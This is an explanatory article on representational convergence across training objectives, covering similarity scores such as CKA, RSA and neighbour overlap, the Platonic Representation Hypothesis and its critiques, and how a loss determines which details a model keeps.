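# Do AI models trained on different objectives learn the same representations?

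## Training objectives, representations and how similarity is scored

Representational convergence is the tendency of separately trained neural networks to organise their inputs in similar ways. A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Training changes the parameters gradually to lower a quantity calculated from the data, called the training objective or loss. The objective defines the model's task, such as filling in a missing word or picking the caption that belongs to a photograph.

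Most large models begin with a long period of such practice on data that nobody has labelled by hand, a stage called pretraining. Next-token prediction directly produces a text generator, but other practice tasks, such as filling in blanks, are mostly a way to get internal vectors that are useful for later tasks. This raises the question of how much those vectors depend on the task that produced them.

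### Four families of objective

Masked prediction hides part of an input and trains the model to restore it from the visible rest. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, applied the idea to text. BERT splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words), and for each hidden position it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i\in M}\log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{\setminus M})\Big]$$

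Here $M$ is the set of hidden positions, $x_{\setminus M}$ is the visible text, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ assigns to the correct token. If that probability is 0.9, the token adds about 0.11 to the loss; if it is 0.01, the token adds 4.6. BERT predicts 15% of the tokens in each sequence, according to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), and each prediction can use words on both sides of the gap. BERT was also trained on a second task, judging whether one sentence follows another, which later work dropped because it made little difference. Two named models seldom differ only in their objective, so comparing them seldom isolates its effect.

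Masking also works on images. The masked autoencoder (MAE) hides patches of an image and is trained to predict their pixels, using squared error instead of log loss.

Next-token prediction, also called autoregressive or causal language modelling, trains a model to predict each token of a text from the tokens before it. The GPT models are the best-known example. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{next}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\Big]$$

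The formula looks almost the same as BERT's, but it conditions on a different set of words. Because of this difference, the probabilities of successive tokens multiply into a probability for the whole text. A next-token model can therefore generate text one token at a time, which BERT is poorly suited to do. The model also computes each token's vector without access to later tokens. In "the bank of the river", GPT's vector for "bank" cannot depend on "river", while BERT's can. *Bringing order into the realm of Transformer-based language models* (2023) draws the same contrast between BERT's two-sided context and GPT's left-to-right one.

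Contrastive learning does not rebuild or continue anything. It trains a model to place matching inputs close together and mismatched inputs far apart. The standard loss, InfoNCE, comes from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018), and *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) gives it in this form:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\exp\big(s(u,v_0)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{i=0}^{K}\exp\big(s(u,v_i)/\tau\big)}\right]$$

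The vector $u$ represents one input, $v_0$ its match, and $v_1,\dots,v_K$ represent $K$ inputs that do not match. The function $s$ is cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two vectors, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. The loss trains the model to identify the match for $u$ among $K+1$ candidates. A model that rates all candidates equally has a loss of $\log(K+1)$.

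CLIP is the contrastive model that comes up most often in comparisons. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced it and trained it on 400 million image-text pairs. CLIP has one encoder (a network that turns an input into a vector) for images and another for text. *DiffCLIP* (2025) explains that CLIP's loss averages the losses from two multiple-choice tests, one that looks for the right text given an image and one that looks for the right image given a text. CLIP's developers had first tried to predict captions, and switching to the contrastive objective made training about four times as efficient, though that leaves open whether the objective also affects the representations learned.

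Joint-embedding prediction trains a model to predict the representation of one part of an input from the representation of another part, without rebuilding the input. The named example is I-JEPA, an image model from *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023). It uses three networks. A target encoder processes the whole image and produces one vector for each patch. A context encoder processes a single block of the image, minus any patches that overlap the blocks to be predicted. A predictor then takes the context encoder's output, plus the locations of $m_b$ target blocks, and outputs a guess at the target encoder's vectors there. The loss is the squared distance between guess and target:

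$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{joint}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{m_b}\sum_{b=1}^{m_b}\sum_{j\in B_b}\big\lVert \hat{s}_j - s_j \big\rVert^2\Big]$$

where $B_b$ is the set of patches in block $b$, $\hat{s}_j$ is the predicted vector for patch $j$, and $s_j$ is the target vector.

If both encoders output the same vector for every image, this loss reaches its minimum even though the model has learned nothing, a failure called collapse. *From Alignment to Prediction* (2026) attributes the avoidance of collapse largely to an asymmetry between the two encoders. Training does not adjust the target encoder directly. Instead, its parameters follow the context encoder's as a slow moving average, $\theta_t \leftarrow \lambda\theta_t + (1-\lambda)\theta_c$, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The target is therefore learned and changes during training, whereas in masked and next-token prediction the data fixes the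 right answer in advance.

### Why nobody compares the vectors directly

A model passes an input through a stack of layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into new ones. The representation of an input at a layer is the vector of numbers that layer computes. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of ways to compare networks, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) collect these vectors in a table with one row for each input and one column for each neuron, where a neuron is one coordinate of the vector.

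Researchers have to choose how to get a single vector for each input. A language model computes one vector for every token, so researchers often average these over the text. Many vision models have an extra position, the class token, that summarizes the picture. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) averaged over tokens for language models, used the class token for vision models, and compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other.

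Two such tables for the same inputs can't be compared by subtracting one from the other, because the numbering of neurons is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons in a layer, together with their outgoing connections, leaves the network's outputs unchanged but exchanges two entries in every vector at that layer. Two models may also have different numbers of neurons, in which case their entries can't be paired one to one.

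Two networks can compute the same outputs even when their activations differ by more than the numbering of neurons. If a layer's activations $X$ feed into a layer with weights $W$, multiplying $X$ by any invertible matrix $A$ and $W$ by its inverse leaves the product $XW$ unchanged. Some early similarity scores were therefore designed to give the same value after any such transformation. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) showed that when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are test inputs, these scores cannot distinguish between any two activation tables whose rank equals the number of inputs, which includes almost all tables of that size. Such transformations also affect training. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, makes faster progress along directions in which the data varies a lot, so the relative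 size of directions carries information.

Kornblith and colleagues settled on a narrower rule. A score should stay the same when all the vectors are rotated or reflected together (which includes renumbering the neurons) or multiplied by the same positive number, but it should be free to change otherwise. To build such a score, researchers measure how similar each pair of inputs is within model A, do the same within model B, and compare the two sets of measurements. Rotation does not affect the distance between two points, and the number of neurons no longer has to match because vectors are not compared across models. The approach also works for models with different kinds of input, provided the inputs come in pairs. For example, researchers compare distances among images in a vision model with distances among their captions in a language model.

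### Three scores

Neighbour overlap is the average share of an input's $k$ nearest neighbours that two models have in common:

$$\text{overlap}_k(X,Y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}$$

$X$ and $Y$ are the two models' tables for the same $n$ inputs, and $N_X(i)$ is the set of the $k$ inputs closest to input $i$ in model $X$, excluding $i$ itself. The score runs from 0, when the models share no neighbours, to 1, when they share all of them. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) uses it as the main measure and calls it mutual nearest-neighbour alignment. Some studies instead divide the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct inputs in the two sets. This version is called Jaccard similarity and gives lower scores for the same pair of models.

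CKA, short for centred kernel alignment, measures how well two models' full tables of pairwise similarities match. Subtract from each column of $X$ and $Y$ its mean, so that both clouds of points are centred on zero. The common linear version is then

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The formula multiplies neurons with neurons, which hides what it does. Kornblith and colleagues point out an identity: the numerator equals the sum, over all pairs of inputs, of the pair's similarity in one model times its similarity in the other, with dot products as the measure of similarity. So CKA is the cosine of the angle between two $n\times n$ similarity tables, each laid out as one long vector. It runs from 0 to 1.

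RSA, representational similarity analysis, came out of neuroscience, where researchers wanted to compare brain recordings with one another and had no common coordinates either. It lists the distance between every pair of inputs in each model, which makes $n(n-1)/2$ numbers per model, and correlates the two lists:

$$\text{RSA}(X,Y) = \rho\big(d_X,\,d_Y\big)$$

Usually $\rho$ is Spearman's correlation, which replaces each number with its rank. A score of 1 means that all pairs of inputs have the same order, from closest to farthest, in both models.

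The scores differ in which changes to a representation leave them unchanged. The comparison below uses Euclidean distance for neighbour overlap and RSA, and the linear version of CKA.

| Change to one model's representations | Neighbour overlap | RSA (rank version) | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renumber, rotate or reflect the coordinates | same | same | same |
| Multiply every vector by one positive number | same | same | same |
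| Add one fixed vector to every representation | same | same | same |
| Distort distances but keep the order of all of them | same | same | can change |
| Distort distances but keep each input's $k$ nearest neighbours | same | can change | can change |
| Stretch some directions more than others | can change | can change | can change |

The choice of distance matters more than the table suggests. Many studies find neighbours by cosine similarity, which changes when a fixed vector is added to every representation. The original form of RSA measured the distance between two vectors by their correlation across neurons, which a rotation can change. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) proves that RSA and CKA are unaffected by rotation only if the underlying distance or similarity is too. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show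 that the score tolerates much less distortion when it correlates the distances themselves instead of their ranks. Multiplying all squared distances by a constant and adding another constant leaves the score unchanged, but nonlinear transformations in general can change it.

### A worked example

Suppose models A and B are each given six pictures, of a cat, a dog, a horse, a cart, a car and a bus. To keep the arithmetic easy, each model represents a picture by a single number, its position on a line, and $k = 2$. Model A keeps the animals apart from the vehicles, while model B puts the horse next to the cart.

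| Input | Position in A | Two nearest in A | Position in B | Two nearest in B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0 | dog, horse | 0 | dog, horse | 2 |
| dog | 1 | cat, horse | 1 | cat, horse | 2 |
| horse | 3 | dog, cat | 7 | cart, car | 0 |
| cart | 10 | car, bus | 8 | horse, car | 1 |
| car | 12 | cart, bus | 11 | bus, cart | 2 |
| bus | 15 | car, cart | 13 | car, cart | 2 |

The horse's row in model B shows how the list comes about. The horse sits at 7, so the cart is 1 away, the car 4, the dog 6, the bus 6 and the cat 7. The two nearest are the cart and the car, and neither is among the horse's neighbours in model A. Adding up the last column gives 9 shared neighbours out of a possible 12, so the neighbour overlap is 9/12 = 0.75. (Two unrelated models would not score 0 here. Gröger and colleagues prove that the expected overlap by chance is $k/(n-1)$, in this case 0.4, and calibration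 is the correction for that.)

The same six pictures give an RSA of about 0.77 and a CKA of about 0.89. When each representation is a single number, CKA is the square of the ordinary correlation between the two columns of positions. CKA is highest here because large distances dominate it, and both models place the cat far from the bus. Neighbour overlap ignores that distance. Huh and colleagues chose neighbour overlap partly because they thought the precise similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not be critical.

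Suppose we copy model A and move the three vehicles 90 units to the right, to 100, 102 and 105. Distances within each group don't change, and every distance between an animal and a vehicle grows by 90. In the original, the largest distance within a group was 5 and the smallest between groups was 7, so the order of all fifteen distances stays the same. Neighbour overlap and RSA between A and the copy are both exactly 1, and CKA is about 0.93.

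Whether those two versions of A hold "the same" representation depends on how it is used. Searching for similar pictures gives identical results with both, but measuring how much farther a cat is from a bus than from a dog gives very different ones.

When scores are perfect, the measures can be ordered by strictness. A CKA of exactly 1 means that all distances match up to one common factor, so RSA must also be 1, and neighbour overlap must then be 1 as long as no two distances tie. The reverse implications do not hold, as the stretched copy shows for CKA. Shi and colleagues order such criteria from strong to weak and argue that studies of the same models reach opposite conclusions partly because they test at different points in that order. Scores below 1 cannot be converted from one measure to another. The same pair of models produced a CKA of 0.89 and a neighbour overlap of 0.75, so the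 higher CKA does not indicate more agreement.

An average also doesn't show where the models disagree. Models A and B score 0.75 overall, but they agree completely on four pictures and not at all on the horse.

### Probes, fine-tuning and the question

Similarity scores compare models with each other but don't measure what their vectors can be used for, which researchers test in two standard ways.

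A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's frozen representations to test what information it can read from them. If a probe as simple as a weighted sum can tell cats from dogs, the representations contain that distinction in an easily usable form, though the model itself may never use it.

Fine-tuning continues to train the model itself on a new task, so its representations change. Devlin and colleagues, for example, added a single output layer to BERT and fine-tuned it. Fine-tuning can also change similarity scores. Huh and colleagues found that CLIP's neighbour overlap with language models fell after CLIP was fine-tuned on image classification.

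Probing tests what a model learned in pretraining, while a good result after fine-tuning may come partly from the new labels. An objective can therefore score poorly on one test and well on the other.

Researchers have compared models from all four families, and they often report more resemblance than the differences between the tasks suggest. Huh and colleagues went furthest with their Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the claim that models with different objectives, data and modalities converge to one shared statistical model of reality. On that view, whether a model fills blanks, continues text, matches pairs or predicts embeddings affects how quickly and efficiently it gets there, and little else. But two models can have a high similarity score and still represent the horse entirely differently. A high score also doesn't show that the later layers of one model could work with the vectors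 of the other, which researchers test separately by model stitching. Even if scores are high across objectives, it remains an open question whether the objective affects what a model learns about the world.

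## The view that the objective washes out as models improve

The fullest case that the objective matters little is the position paper by Huh and three colleagues at MIT that introduced the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It combines other people's results with several new experiments and some mathematics. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners know the objects outside only by the shadows on the wall. In the analogy, the models are the prisoners and the training data are the shadows. In Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), Phillip Isola, the senior author, explained the match between language and vision models by calling them "both shadows of the same world".

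### Agreement, and agreement on reality

The hypothesis claims that models grow more alike as they get better, even when they differ in objective, architecture and data. Bansal and colleagues had already described that possibility in 2021 and named it the Anna Karenina scenario, after Tolstoy's line about happy families. The hypothesis also claims that good models agree on a statistical model of reality. Huh and colleagues define this as the joint distribution of the events that produce the data, which is roughly how likely each event is and which events go together.

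Good models could learn similar representations without those representations reflecting reality. If several labs train on the same scrape of the web, their better models may just be better at capturing the quirks of that scrape. Similarity is harder to explain this way between models with different training data, and harder still between a model that has only seen text and one that has only seen images. The argument therefore relies heavily on comparisons across modalities.

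As part of their broader claim that models come to agree, Huh and colleagues predict that differences between the representations learned under different objectives shrink as models scale. The prediction applies only to methods that meet some general conditions, such as modelling which events occur together. They allow that some objectives are more efficient than others, so they don't predict that two models of ordinary size will match.

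### Seventy-eight vision models

Huh and colleagues first ran 1,000 photographs from Places-365, a dataset of scenes, through 78 vision models and computed the neighbour overlap between models with $k = 10$. They also trained linear probes on each model for the 19 classification tasks of VTAB, a benchmark that mixes natural photographs with more specialised images. They counted a task as solved if the probe reached at least 80% of the best result among the 78 models. Then they grouped the models by how many tasks they solved and averaged the overlap within each group.

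The groups of models that solved more tasks had higher overlap in their representations. Huh and colleagues adapted Tolstoy to describe the result: "all strong models are alike, each weak model is weak in its own way".

Most of the 78 models were trained with similar objectives. Sixty are ResNets (an older, convolutional type of image network) trained with contrastive losses, and they differ mainly in their training images, which range from ordinary photographs to synthetic pictures. Another ResNet is untrained, with random weights. The other 17 are vision transformers, and only they include models trained by classification with labels, by masked prediction (MAE), or by DINO, which trains a network to match a slowly updated copy of itself on different crops of an image. CLIP is also among these 17. The weak models may therefore differ mainly because they were trained on unusual images. The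 result fits the view that competent models agree, but it could look much the same even if the objective mattered a good deal.

A later and larger comparison gives this view mixed support. Hebart (2026), in *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, broke down the similarity structure of 162 vision models into a small set of dimensions and estimated how often each one reappears across models. Differences in objective did not explain which dimensions were common to many models, which is consistent with Huh and colleagues' account. But model size and performance did not explain it either, and on that account they should matter most.

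### Pictures and their captions

Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models using 1,024 captioned images from WIT, a dataset built from Wikipedia. They gave the images to the vision models and the captions to the language models. They then computed the neighbour overlap, again with $k = 10$, for every pair of a language-model layer and a vision-model layer, and kept the highest score.

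The language models came from three families, BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA, all of which learn by next-token prediction. The vision models learned by classifying labelled images, by masked prediction, by DINOv2 (a successor of DINO) or by CLIP's contrastive matching. Huh and colleagues measured how well each language model predicted 4 million tokens of web text. Language models that predicted the text better overlapped more with the vision models, and the relation was close to linear. Better vision models also overlapped more with the language models.

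This is the paper's most direct evidence about the objective. LLaMA learned to continue text, and DINOv2 learned from unlabelled images, so they share neither an objective nor a type of input. Yet language models that were better at predicting the next token had neighbourhoods closer to those of an image model. If the objective alone determined the representation, there would be no obvious reason for better next-token prediction to bring them closer.

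Agreement depended on how the vision model was trained. CLIP, which was trained with captions, scored highest. Its objective and its data both differ from MAE's, so the experiment can't show which accounts for the advantage.

Huh and colleagues also found that language models with higher overlap with DINOv2 did better on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The relation was linear on HellaSwag, while GSM8K scores rose sharply only at the higher levels of overlap. They read this as a sign that models that converge more also model the world more accurately. Model size is a simpler explanation, because larger language models tend to do better at mathematics and also have higher overlap. The two would therefore rise together even if a vision-like geometry didn't help with arithmetic.

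The pattern also appears beyond captions and photographs. In *The Platonic Universe*, Duraphe, Smith and colleagues compared models on images and spectra of galaxies and found that neighbour overlap generally rose with model capacity.

The trend depends on how researchers measure it. When Huh and colleagues represented a caption by the vector of its last token, they saw no strong signal, and averaging over all the tokens worked better. CKA gave only a very weak trend, even between models of the same modality. The trend became clearer as they restricted the comparison to smaller neighbourhoods. Researchers who later re-measured the trend with a correction for chance disagree about how much of it remains. Gröger and colleagues still claim convergence, but only for neighbourhoods. Shi and colleagues consider global convergence an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation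 Hypothesis?* (2026) reports convergence beyond neighbourhoods, but it weakens when the test requires distances to match.

### Three pressures toward one solution

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence, based on the number of tasks, the size of the model and the tendency of networks to find simple solutions.

Every task rules out some representations. A representation that only has to separate animals from vehicles can discard everything else about a picture. If it must also support judging size and telling day from night, it has to keep that information, and fewer representations qualify. Any representation that works for a whole list of tasks also works for part of the list, so adding tasks can only shrink the set of solutions. Cao and Yamins call this the contravariance principle.

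The argument applies to pretraining because the common objectives are large collections of tasks. Predicting the next word of a chemistry textbook takes different knowledge from predicting the next word of a court ruling. In masked prediction, each random mask creates a new task, and a contrastive loss amounts to many classification problems at once. Very different objectives may therefore impose similar constraints. But even if few solutions satisfy those constraints, they can differ greatly. Suppose two representations both encode size and species, but the first gives far more weight to size. Both can solve the same tasks with a suitable probe, yet a pony may be closer to a large dog in the first and closer to a horse in the second.

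The argument from size assumes that an objective has a best representation. Small models may be unable to express it, so two small models of different design end up with different approximations. Larger models can express more functions and are more likely to reach the best one, whatever their design. Huh and colleagues extend this to different objectives, provided that the objectives "share similar minimizers", meaning that a representation that minimises one loss must come close to minimising the other.

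The claim that the objective washes out depends on the objectives having the same optimum. If masked prediction and contrastive learning have different optima, larger models will get closer to their own optima, and scale could make the difference between them clearer. Huh and colleagues state this condition but do not prove that commonly used objectives meet it.

Size also creates a difficulty for the argument, because a model with a billion parameters can fit the same data in many ways, some very convoluted. Two large models could therefore give identical answers but have quite different representations. Huh and colleagues reply that deep networks favour simple fits, partly because of deliberate penalties such as weight decay, which keeps the parameters small, and partly even without any penalty. They hypothesise that this preference strengthens as models grow. They also argue that if the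 laws of nature are simple, a preference for simple solutions favours representations that reflect them. The condition on minimisers still applies, because the simplest solution to one task need not be the simplest solution to another.

### From a contrastive loss to co-occurrence

The mathematical part of the paper works out what the shared representation could look like. Huh and colleagues describe it as a starting point for a fuller theory, and it concerns an idealised world made of a sequence of separate events. A model sees observations of those events, and two observations $a$ and $b$ co-occur if they appear within a fixed time window of each other. Let $P_{\text{co}}(a,b)$ be the probability of drawing $a$ and $b$ as a co-occurring pair, and let $P(a)$ and $P(b)$ be their overall frequencies. Their pointwise mutual information, or PMI, is

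$$\text{PMI}(a,b) = \log\frac{P_{\text{co}}(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

PMI is zero if $a$ and $b$ appear together as often as they would by chance, positive if more often, and negative if less often. Suppose red and orange each make up 10% of observations. By chance, 1% of pairs would be red with orange. If 4% are, the ratio is 4 and the PMI is $\log 4 \approx 1.39$.

Now train a contrastive model to tell real pairs from random ones. With probability $p$ it receives a pair that co-occurred, and otherwise it receives two observations drawn independently. The model turns each observation into a vector $f(a)$ and scores the pair by the inner product $g = \langle f(a), f(b)\rangle$. The logistic function $\sigma(g) = 1/(1+e^{-g})$ converts the score into a probability that the pair is real. For a given $a$ and $b$, the expected loss is

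$$-\,p\,P_{\text{co}}(a,b)\,\log\sigma(g)\;-\;(1-p)\,P(a)P(b)\,\log\big(1-\sigma(g)\big)$$

The first term is the penalty for doubting a real pair, weighted by how often such pairs come up, and the second is the penalty for accepting a random one. Setting the derivative with respect to $g$ to zero gives the best probability:

$$\sigma(g) = \frac{p\,P_{\text{co}}(a,b)}{p\,P_{\text{co}}(a,b) + (1-p)\,P(a)P(b)}$$

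This is the true share of real pairs among all the times the model meets $a$ with $b$. Solving for $g$ gives

$$\langle f(a), f(b)\rangle = \text{PMI}(a,b) + \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

At the optimum, the inner product of two vectors equals the PMI of what they represent, plus a constant. In the colour example with $p = 0.5$, the constant is zero. The best score for red with orange is 1.39, so the model gives the pair an 80% chance of being real.

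InfoNCE, the contrastive loss from the first section, gives nearly the same result. Adding the same amount to the scores of all candidates for a given $a$ leaves the loss unchanged, so the optimum is PMI plus an offset $c(a)$ that could differ for each $a$. But inner products and PMI are both symmetric, so $c(a) = c(b)$ for every pair, and the offset is again one constant. The temperature $\tau$ only multiplies the scores by a fixed factor.

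A gap remains, because a table of inner products can't hold arbitrary numbers. For example, no vector has a negative inner product with itself. Huh and colleagues prove that an exact solution exists if the world is smooth enough, meaning that every event co-occurs strongly with itself, while different events all co-occur at almost the same rate, never above chance. This is a severe requirement. With 1,000 equally common events, the co-occurrence ratios of different events would have to stay within about 1% of one another. It would also exclude the example above, in which red and orange co-occur more often than chance. Huh and colleagues concede that the condition is somewhat strict, and they note that models can converge without representing PMI exactly. Worlds that violate the condition may still have exact solutions, since it is sufficient but not necessary.

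### The same events through different senses

The step from one modality to all of them is short. Huh and colleagues assume that each kind of observation is one-to-one: every event produces exactly one image and exactly one text, and different events never produce the same one. Under that assumption, an observation only gives the event a new name. If the event "red" happens near the event "orange" in 4% of pairs, the red patch appears near the orange patch in 4% of pairs, and so does the word "red" near the word "orange". The probabilities don't change, so PMI doesn't either. For a contrastive image model $f_X$ and a contrastive text model $f_Y$ trained on the same world,

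$$\langle f_X(x_a), f_X(x_b)\rangle - c_X \;=\; \text{PMI}(z_a,z_b) \;=\; \langle f_Y(y_a), f_Y(y_b)\rangle - c_Y$$

where $z_a$ is an event, $x_a$ its image, $y_a$ its text, and $c_X$ and $c_Y$ are the two constants.

The constants don't affect the comparison. The squared distance between two vectors is $\langle u,u\rangle + \langle v,v\rangle - 2\langle u,v\rangle$, so a constant added to all three inner products cancels. The distances between inputs would therefore be the same in both models, and all three scores from the first section would equal 1 when computed with Euclidean distances.

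The proof covers models trained on different modalities but with the same objective. Both models learn contrastively and use the same window to decide what counts as a pair, so the proof doesn't show that a contrastive model and a masked one reach the same optimum. Huh and colleagues address this gap by citing theoretical and empirical work suggesting that predictive models also learn co-occurrence relations. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, call the contrastive argument idealised and offer a separate theorem for joint-embedding models. *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (2026) disputes a proof of that kind.

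### Colour as a test case

Colours suit the theory well because a colour word and a patch of that colour correspond to nearly the same event. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (*Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, 2021) had already tested whether models that only read text arrange colour words the way people perceive colours. They took the 18 most common terms from data in which 51 people named 330 colour chips. Each term has an average position in CIELAB, a colour space in which distance approximates perceived difference. They then placed each term in a set of matching sentences about objects, averaged the model's vectors for it, and compared the similarities among terms with those in CIELAB. They scored the match with a form of RSA that uses Kendall's rank correlation, where 0 means no relation.

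BERT reached 0.24 at its best layer. ELECTRA, a model that learns to spot which words in a text have been replaced, reached 0.23. These scores are modest, but they were significant with only 18 terms, and they disappeared when the colours were shuffled. BERT placed violet close to purple, lavender and pink, and far from olive and black, as people do. The two objectives gave nearly the same score, as the convergence view predicts.

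Abdou and colleagues found that larger BERT models matched colour perception better, with scores rising from 0.08 for the smallest to 0.24 for the large one. But a plain table of PMI values, computed from words at most three positions apart, scored 0.17, and fastText, a much simpler set of word vectors, scored 0.23. By this measure, most of the colour structure was available in word co-occurrence, which supports the PMI account but leaves less for large models to add.

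Huh and colleagues repeated the study with 20 colours and added images. For text they used RoBERTa, which learns by masked prediction, and SimCSE, which learns contrastively. For images they computed the PMI table directly, without a neural network, by sampling 300,000 pixel colours from small photographs and counting which colours occurred within four pixels of each other. They then turned each set of similarities into a three-dimensional arrangement of colours, and rotated and scaled it to fit CIELAB as well as possible. All the resulting arrangements resemble the human layout.

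The result illustrates the claim well, because counting colours in neighbouring pixels and training on sentences lead to roughly the same arrangement of colours. But it is weaker evidence about objectives than it seems. SimCSE is a pretrained RoBERTa that has been trained further, so the agreement between the two models isn't independent. The pixel representation is what the theory predicts a contrastive model would learn, and no such model was trained to check. Colour also has only three perceptual dimensions, which leaves less room for disagreement than most subjects do.

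### What Huh and colleagues concede

The highest overlap in the image-caption experiment was 0.16 out of a possible 1. A language model and a vision model with that score share on average 1.6 of an input's ten nearest neighbours, whereas chance would give about 0.1 neighbours for a single pair of layers. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a major difference that still needs explaining. Larger models have not obviously closed that gap. On the same 1,024 pairs, Balestriero and LeCun measured 0.154 between DINOv2 and the 72-billion-parameter language model Qwen2.5-72B. They got 0.184 with a text model more than 600 times smaller by changing its training data so that its matching pairs were two descriptions of the same scene. That result is evidence against the view that size matters more than the training task.

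Real observations are also not one-to-one. The word "apple" leaves out whether the apple is red or green, which a photograph shows. Huh and colleagues doubt that language can convey the experience of a total solar eclipse, or that an image can convey the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech". Their proof doesn't strictly hold in such cases. They suggest a weaker version in which two models agree only up to a limit set by the information their inputs share and the capacity of each model. As a first test, they had a language model shorten detailed image descriptions to various lengths, and found that longer versions led to more overlap with vision models.

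Alexei Efros, a Berkeley researcher who has advised three of the four, told Quanta Magazine that the images and captions in the Wikipedia data contain very similar information by design. Most of what people encounter is hard to translate, he said, which is why they visit museums instead of reading the catalogue. If he is right, the choice of test data makes convergence more likely to appear. The caption-length result suggests that he has a point, since the amount of shared information changed the score. Isola answers that science looks for what is universal, and that cases of agreement explain more than cases of disagreement.

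Huh and colleagues also limit the claim to systems that must do many things well. A program that keeps a car in its lane and one that predicts protein structures may have little in common, and each may do better with shortcuts that don't rely on a general picture of the world. They see less convergence in robotics, which has no standard way to represent the state of the world and lacks varied data, partly because, they argue, the hardware is slow and expensive.

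Finally, they concede that models could resemble each other because the people who build them make similar choices, even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. Researchers often aim for systems that reason and perform like humans, and they favour designs that run well on the available chips.

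## The view that the objective decides what a model keeps

The opposing view is that the training objective determines which differences between inputs a model has to record. Two photographs may differ in thousands of ways, and a vector of about a thousand numbers can't hold them all.

Each of the losses in the first section scores a prediction of some target, such as a hidden word, a matching caption or a vector. Call the target $T$ and the visible input $x$. If two inputs $x$ and $x'$ satisfy

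$$P(T\mid x) = P(T\mid x')$$

for every possible target, a model can give both the same vector without raising its loss. If the probabilities differ, merging the two inputs makes the prediction worse for at least one of them. (This holds for losses built on log probabilities. Under squared error only the average target matters.) The target therefore sets a minimum for what the representation must contain.

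Some losses also discourage a model from keeping more than the objective requires. Contrastive learning compares the vectors directly, so a useless detail makes matching pairs less similar and raises the loss. Many contrastive models weaken this effect by placing a small network between the representation and the loss and removing it after training. A masked autoencoder can keep useless details without this penalty because it passes its vectors to a decoder, a second network that can ignore whatever doesn't help rebuild the picture.

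### One photograph under four losses

A photograph shows a brown dog lying in long grass and facing left, with a red bicycle behind it. The caption is "Our dog waiting by the bike".

Pixel reconstruction adds up squared errors over pixels, so a detail's effect on the loss depends on its area and contrast. If grass covers 60% of a photo of a dog and the dog's eye covers 0.1%, the same error per pixel adds 600 times as much to the loss in the grass as in the eye. Position, lighting and texture affect the hidden pixels, so recording them lowers the loss. Recognising the dog also helps the model predict a hidden ear, but so do many other kinds of information.

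Contrastive learning on altered copies makes two versions of the photograph, for example by cropping, mirroring and recolouring it, and trains the model to match them to each other among copies of other photographs. The direction the dog faces doesn't help because mirroring changes it, and neither does the red of the bicycle if the alterations shift colours. The presence of a dog and a bicycle survives these changes and distinguishes this photograph from most others. The engineers who choose the alterations therefore also choose what the model discards.

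Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, solved both kinds of training exactly for linear models, whose outputs are weighted sums of the input values. (Their version of copy matching replaces the mismatched examples with a rule that keeps the vectors spread out.) Suppose that each detail varies along its own direction, with variance $s$ across photographs, and that the alterations add variance $a$ along it. If the model has room for only a few directions, their solutions imply that it keeps those with the highest values of

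$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{s+a}}\ \ \text{(reconstruction)}\qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{s}{s+a}\ \ \text{(matching copies)}$$

Suppose a model can keep only one direction. The dog's shape has variance $s = 4$, to which the alterations add $a = 0.4$, and the grass texture has variance $s = 100$. If the alterations don't touch the grass, both methods keep the grass. Copy matching switches to the dog once the alterations add a variance of more than 10 to the grass, while reconstruction switches only above 2,650. If the grass instead has a variance of 1 and the alterations leave it alone, reconstruction keeps the dog and copy matching keeps the grass. This agrees with the general conclusion of Van Assel and colleagues, who prefer reconstruction when irrelevant detail is weak and copy matching when it is strong.

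Image-text matching rewards a model for keeping whatever helps it pick the right caption. Detecting a dog or a bike helps, but captions seldom mention how the grass grows or which way a dog faces. In the idealised result of the previous section, the best score for a photograph and a caption is their PMI plus a constant, so two photographs with the same PMI for every caption can share one vector. What helps also depends on the other captions in the comparison. If none of them mentions a dog, detecting the dog is enough and detecting the bike adds little. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) counts a caption as one more view of an image, alongside crops and blurred copies. On that reading, people who write captions influence what the model keeps, as engineers do when they choose alterations.

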